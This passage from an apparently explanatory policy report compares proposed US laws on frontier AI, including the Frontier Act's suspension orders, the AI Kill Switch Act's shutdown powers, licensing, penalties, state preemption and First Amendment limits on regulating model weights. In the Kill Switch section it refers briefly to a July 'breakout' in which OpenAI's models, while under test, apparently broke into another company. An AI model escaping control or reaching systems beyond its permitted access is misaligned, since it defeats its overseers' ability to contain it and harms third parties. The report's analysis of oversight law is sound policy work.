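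The timetable is also slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June to write the rules for assessors, and large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. The biggest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with capacity to take a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If Commerce issued it in October 2027, the first assessment might not arrive until spring 2029, after Trump's term has ended.

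### Who could switch a model off

The Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a present or impending danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order first and make a full written finding later. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

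Under these rules, a provisional order against Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 could have lasted until 27 July, longer than the 18 days of the real controls. But Anthropic would have received the government's evidence in a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. Until Commerce issued a final order, courts could have heard only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional.

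The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This is the strongest limit on the executive in any of the proposals, but officials could avoid it by giving a different reason for a restriction. Commerce's June letter did not mention catastrophe, and a similar letter about foreign military use might fall outside the clause. A president might also claim independent power under the Constitution, although in Justice Jackson's ranking that power is weakest when it conflicts with a statute.

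Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the Frontier Act. It would make large companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA's director, order a shutdown. Its threshold is the cost of the computing power, set at $100 million. At a chip price of $1.50 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that buys

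($100 million / $1.50) × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

so the line begins close to the American ones and rises automatically as computing gets cheaper.

Officials could act under this bill only after an incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills ten people or costs $100 million. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit. Incidents during structured testing would not count. OpenAI could have argued that July's breakout was exempt because it was testing the models at the time, and the government could have answered that breaking into another company is no longer a test. The Frontier Act has no such exemption for loss of control, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it.

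Unlike the other two bills, a 2025 Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make the government examine a model before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's compulsory programme in the Department of Energy, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives its threshold and fines.

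| Proposal | Threshold | Who tests or assesses | Main sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Developer, auditors and licensed private assessors | $1 million a day; $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing and $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody before release; CISA checks that companies obey orders | $2 million a day; $20 million a day over emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
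| Great American AI Act | $500 million in yearly revenue | Licensed private auditors; voluntary federal testing | $1 million per violation | Discussion draft |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the Frontier Act went to two House committees on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus in Congress partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

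Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees more appetite for strict rules among the incoming members but expects any bill to need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier and Kill Switch bills early attempts. It wants any restriction on a model, under whatever legal authority, to come with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn it. Under both bills, Congress would be told of an order, but neither bill gives it a special procedure for cancelling one.

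A federal law could also remove rules that are already in force. The Frontier Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. That covers most of what California and New York require, although lawyers could argue over whether an existing law is "new". The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but the Frontier Act's ban has no end date. If Congress passed the act, California developers might be freed from duties that apply today before federal officials had finished writing the replacements.

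### Could Congress require approval before release?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it takes a step of great economic or political importance. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher conclude that compulsory approval of AI models would therefore need a new statute. The doctrine leaves Congress free to act, but the powers Congress grants are safer from legal challenge if they are drafted precisely. The Frontier Act explicitly grants the power to suspend a model, so that power looks fairly safe. An official who relied on the power to license assessors to demand a licence for every model would have a much weaker legal case.

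The First Amendment limits Congress as well, but it is unsettled whether it covers a model's weights. In the leading precedent, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Courts sided with him on source code, which programmers write and read, but Mark and Scher read the appeals court as excluding object code, which only instructs a machine. They think weights are closer to object code because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for meaning. They think the algorithms behind a model are probably protected. The Bernstein ruling is not binding, and a court could decide that publishing weights is a way of sharing research.

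Even a court that treated weights as speech might accept a licensing system. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of expression if officials decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licensing law, whether or not weights are speech. By that standard, the Frontier Act's ban on early court review is the provision most open to challenge. Trump's voluntary framework has no known appeal process, but a judge would have less to strike down as long as it stays voluntary.

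Open-weight models raise the speech problem most directly. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. A ban on publishing research would be even harder to defend because, as Mark and Scher explain, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research did not have to meet that test because it was not a ban.

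Even a law that survives every challenge may be slow to apply. Mark and Scher consider federal rulemaking procedures the largest obstacle to approval regulation, because agencies could take longer to write a rule than developers take to build the next model.

### Thresholds, testers and penalties

All three legislatures published a threshold in the text of the law, because they chose something easy to count. Biden's 2023 order did too, so an executive order can also include one. Trump's order instead uses a classified test of hacking ability. The EU comes closest to that approach with its power to designate models for their capabilities, but its normal trigger is a computing figure. A law that used a secret capability test would probably run into the same difficulties as the NSA.

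Like the order, the statutes do not provide testers. The EU, California and New York all rely on developers to evaluate their own models, and the institute with the best public record of testing has no statutory basis. This suggests that the shortage of skilled testers and the reluctance to delay releases matter more than the legal form. Congress could still help by guaranteeing CAISI access to unreleased models and paying for more staff.

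Legislation makes the clearest difference to penalties, since neither executive order set any. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million under European law and $1 million per violation under California's. Such a company takes in about $55 million a day, so releasing a model one day early could be worth far more than the Californian fine. The Frontier Act's daily fines would add up to $365 million over a year for a single continuing violation.

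The American state laws mostly punish failures to publish, report or keep a promise, which officials can check without testing a model. New York's original bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban in the amendments.
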